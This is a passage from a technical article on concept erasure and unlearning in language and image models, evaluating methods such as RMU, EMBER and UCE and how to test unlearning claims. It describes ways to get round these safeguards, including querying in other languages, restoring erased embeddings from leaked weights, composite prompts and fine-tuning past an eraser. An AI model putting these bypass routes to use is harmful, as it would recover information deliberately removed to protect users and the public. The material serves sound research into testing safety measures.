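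The results depend on the format of the questions. When Llama wrote its own answers, RMU alone left 4.2% accuracy on the concept, and adding EMBER raised this to 8.1%. But RMU alone also cut accuracy on similar topics from 79.3% to 44.9%, compared with 56.4% when EMBER was added. Suslik and colleagues kept PISCES out of their main comparison because it targets open-ended generation and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model may therefore fail to produce an answer that it can still recognise.

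EMBER mostly damages words that have little use outside the erased concept. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

EMBER edits only English tokens, so a question in another language could still elicit the concept. It also leaves the output matrix unedited. Models such as Gemma originally use the same matrix for input and output, so an attacker with the weights could restore the original embeddings by copying the output matrix over the edited ones.

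### Last-token erasure in image generators

Text-to-image models give a direct example of an eraser fitted on the wrong unit. The text encoder produces a vector for each token of the prompt, and the image model attends to all of them. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices that turn these vectors into keys and values, so that the target concept (such as "golf ball") produces roughly the same keys and values as a harmless replacement ("sphere").

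According to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, UCE's official code fits this edit using only the last token of the target phrase. The new matrix then applies to every token, but it changes some much more than others. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix, $W$ the edited one, $c$ the vector for the last token and $c^*$ the replacement's vector. For any other token with vector $p$,

$$(W-W_0)\,p=(c^\top N^{-1}p)\;W_0(c^*-c),\qquad N=cc^\top+\sum_j c_jc_j^\top,$$

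where the $c_j$ are the vectors of concepts to preserve. The edit changes "golf" only to the extent that its vector resembles the one for "ball", as measured by $N^{-1}$. The image model can still use "golf", and a "golf sphere" looks a lot like a golf ball. "Cassette" has the same effect in "cassette player".

The table shows how often an image classifier still recognised the object in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

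| Object | Version 1.4, before | After | Version 1.5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 99% | 56% | 100% | 61% |
| Cassette player | 78% | 12% | 60% | 41% |

The paper reports that fitting the edit on all the tokens of the phrase reduced recognition from 12% to 2%. It attributes this result to the golf ball, but the starting figure matches the one for the cassette player in version 1.4, so the result is probably for the cassette player.

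The same last-token edit removed chain saws, garbage trucks and French horns completely. The words "chain", "garbage" and "French" probably suggest the object much less than "golf" or "cassette" does. Testing only those three phrases would not have revealed the problem with editing only the last token.

#### Composite prompts

Covering the whole target phrase is still not enough if users can describe the concept in other ways. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasers on prompts that combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. In one example, all the erasers removed "bird", but the edited models still produced a red bird when asked for one. Across all prompts containing an erased concept, the object still appeared in 23% to 35% of images, depending on the eraser, compared with about 92% for the unedited model.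 This may be because the text encoder's attention changes the vector for "bird" when "red" comes before it, so the edit no longer fits that vector.

Broad concepts were much harder to erase. After the researchers erased a category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car" or "red car", usually still worked. In seven of the 11 categories, more than 80% of the images still showed something from the erased category, whichever eraser they used. The problem was the label chosen for erasure, which did not cover the narrower concepts, just as erasing "noun" may not erase "plural noun".

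The erasers also damaged other images. Objects that should have been unaffected appeared in 53% to 68% of the images whose prompts included them, down from about 92%. Attributes of an erased object often moved to another object in the image, so a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird.

### Evidence for an unlearning claim

Each of the four claims needs its own test, and the best comparison is usually a model that never had the information.

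| Claim | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| A probe cannot read the information | New linear and nonlinear probes on held-out texts, at single positions and across positions, in the edited layer and later ones | Shuffled labels, and a model that never had the information |
| The model does not output it | Written and multiple-choice answers, rephrased and composite prompts, other languages, questions that take several steps, adversarial prompts | The same questions put to a model that never had it |
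| The weights do not hold it | Training on related text without the answers, then asking for them | A model that never had it, after the same training |
| Further training does not restore it quickly | Training on the information itself, and on ordinary data | The amount of training that a model without it needs |

Relearning figures are hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never learned the concept. Rupa and Andy could restore an erased secret in their small model with one to three training steps, but the training itself supplies the secret, so the speed means little unless a model that never held it would take longer. The 35% accuracy after retraining with SNMF and EMBER is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a model with no prior knowledge of a concept might also score above 25% after training on several paragraphs about it.

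Making the comparison model for a large language model means retraining it without the information, which takes a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then erasing them takes less. But when Rupa and Andy fine-tuned a secret into Pythia-70M, a probe trained on naturally memorised text detected it no better than chance. Erasure that works on recently added facts may therefore not work on what a model learned in its original training.

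Every test also needs to measure damage to closely related topics. RMU lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 3 points but lowered its score for written answers on similar topics by more than 34, so a general benchmark alone would have missed most of the harm.

### Erasure as a filter on a frozen model

Activation erasure is reasonable when one organisation controls every run of the model. The organisation can keep the weights frozen on its own servers and apply the eraser each time someone sends a prompt. Because users receive only text, they cannot switch the eraser off, train a probe on the activations or fine-tune the weights. The organisation therefore needs to justify a claim only about the model's outputs.

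LEACE's certificate does not establish that claim, because later layers can restore an erased concept, as they did in AION-1. The organisation has to test the outputs of the whole system with the eraser running at every position, including special tokens and generated tokens. It can then say that the service did not reveal the information in those tests, but not that the information is gone from the model. The service may also repeat the information when a user pastes a document containing it into the prompt, regardless of what the weights contain.

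Because the weights stay the same, the organisation can easily refit the filter when a new prompt gets through, or turn it off for authorised staff. But selling fine-tuning access would weaken it, because a network can learn to work around an eraser during training, as the bird classifier did. The filter also gives no protection if the weights leak. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same point about unlearning a concept by steering activations with sparse autoencoders, where the edits do not persist in the model and so fail against an attacker with access to its internals.
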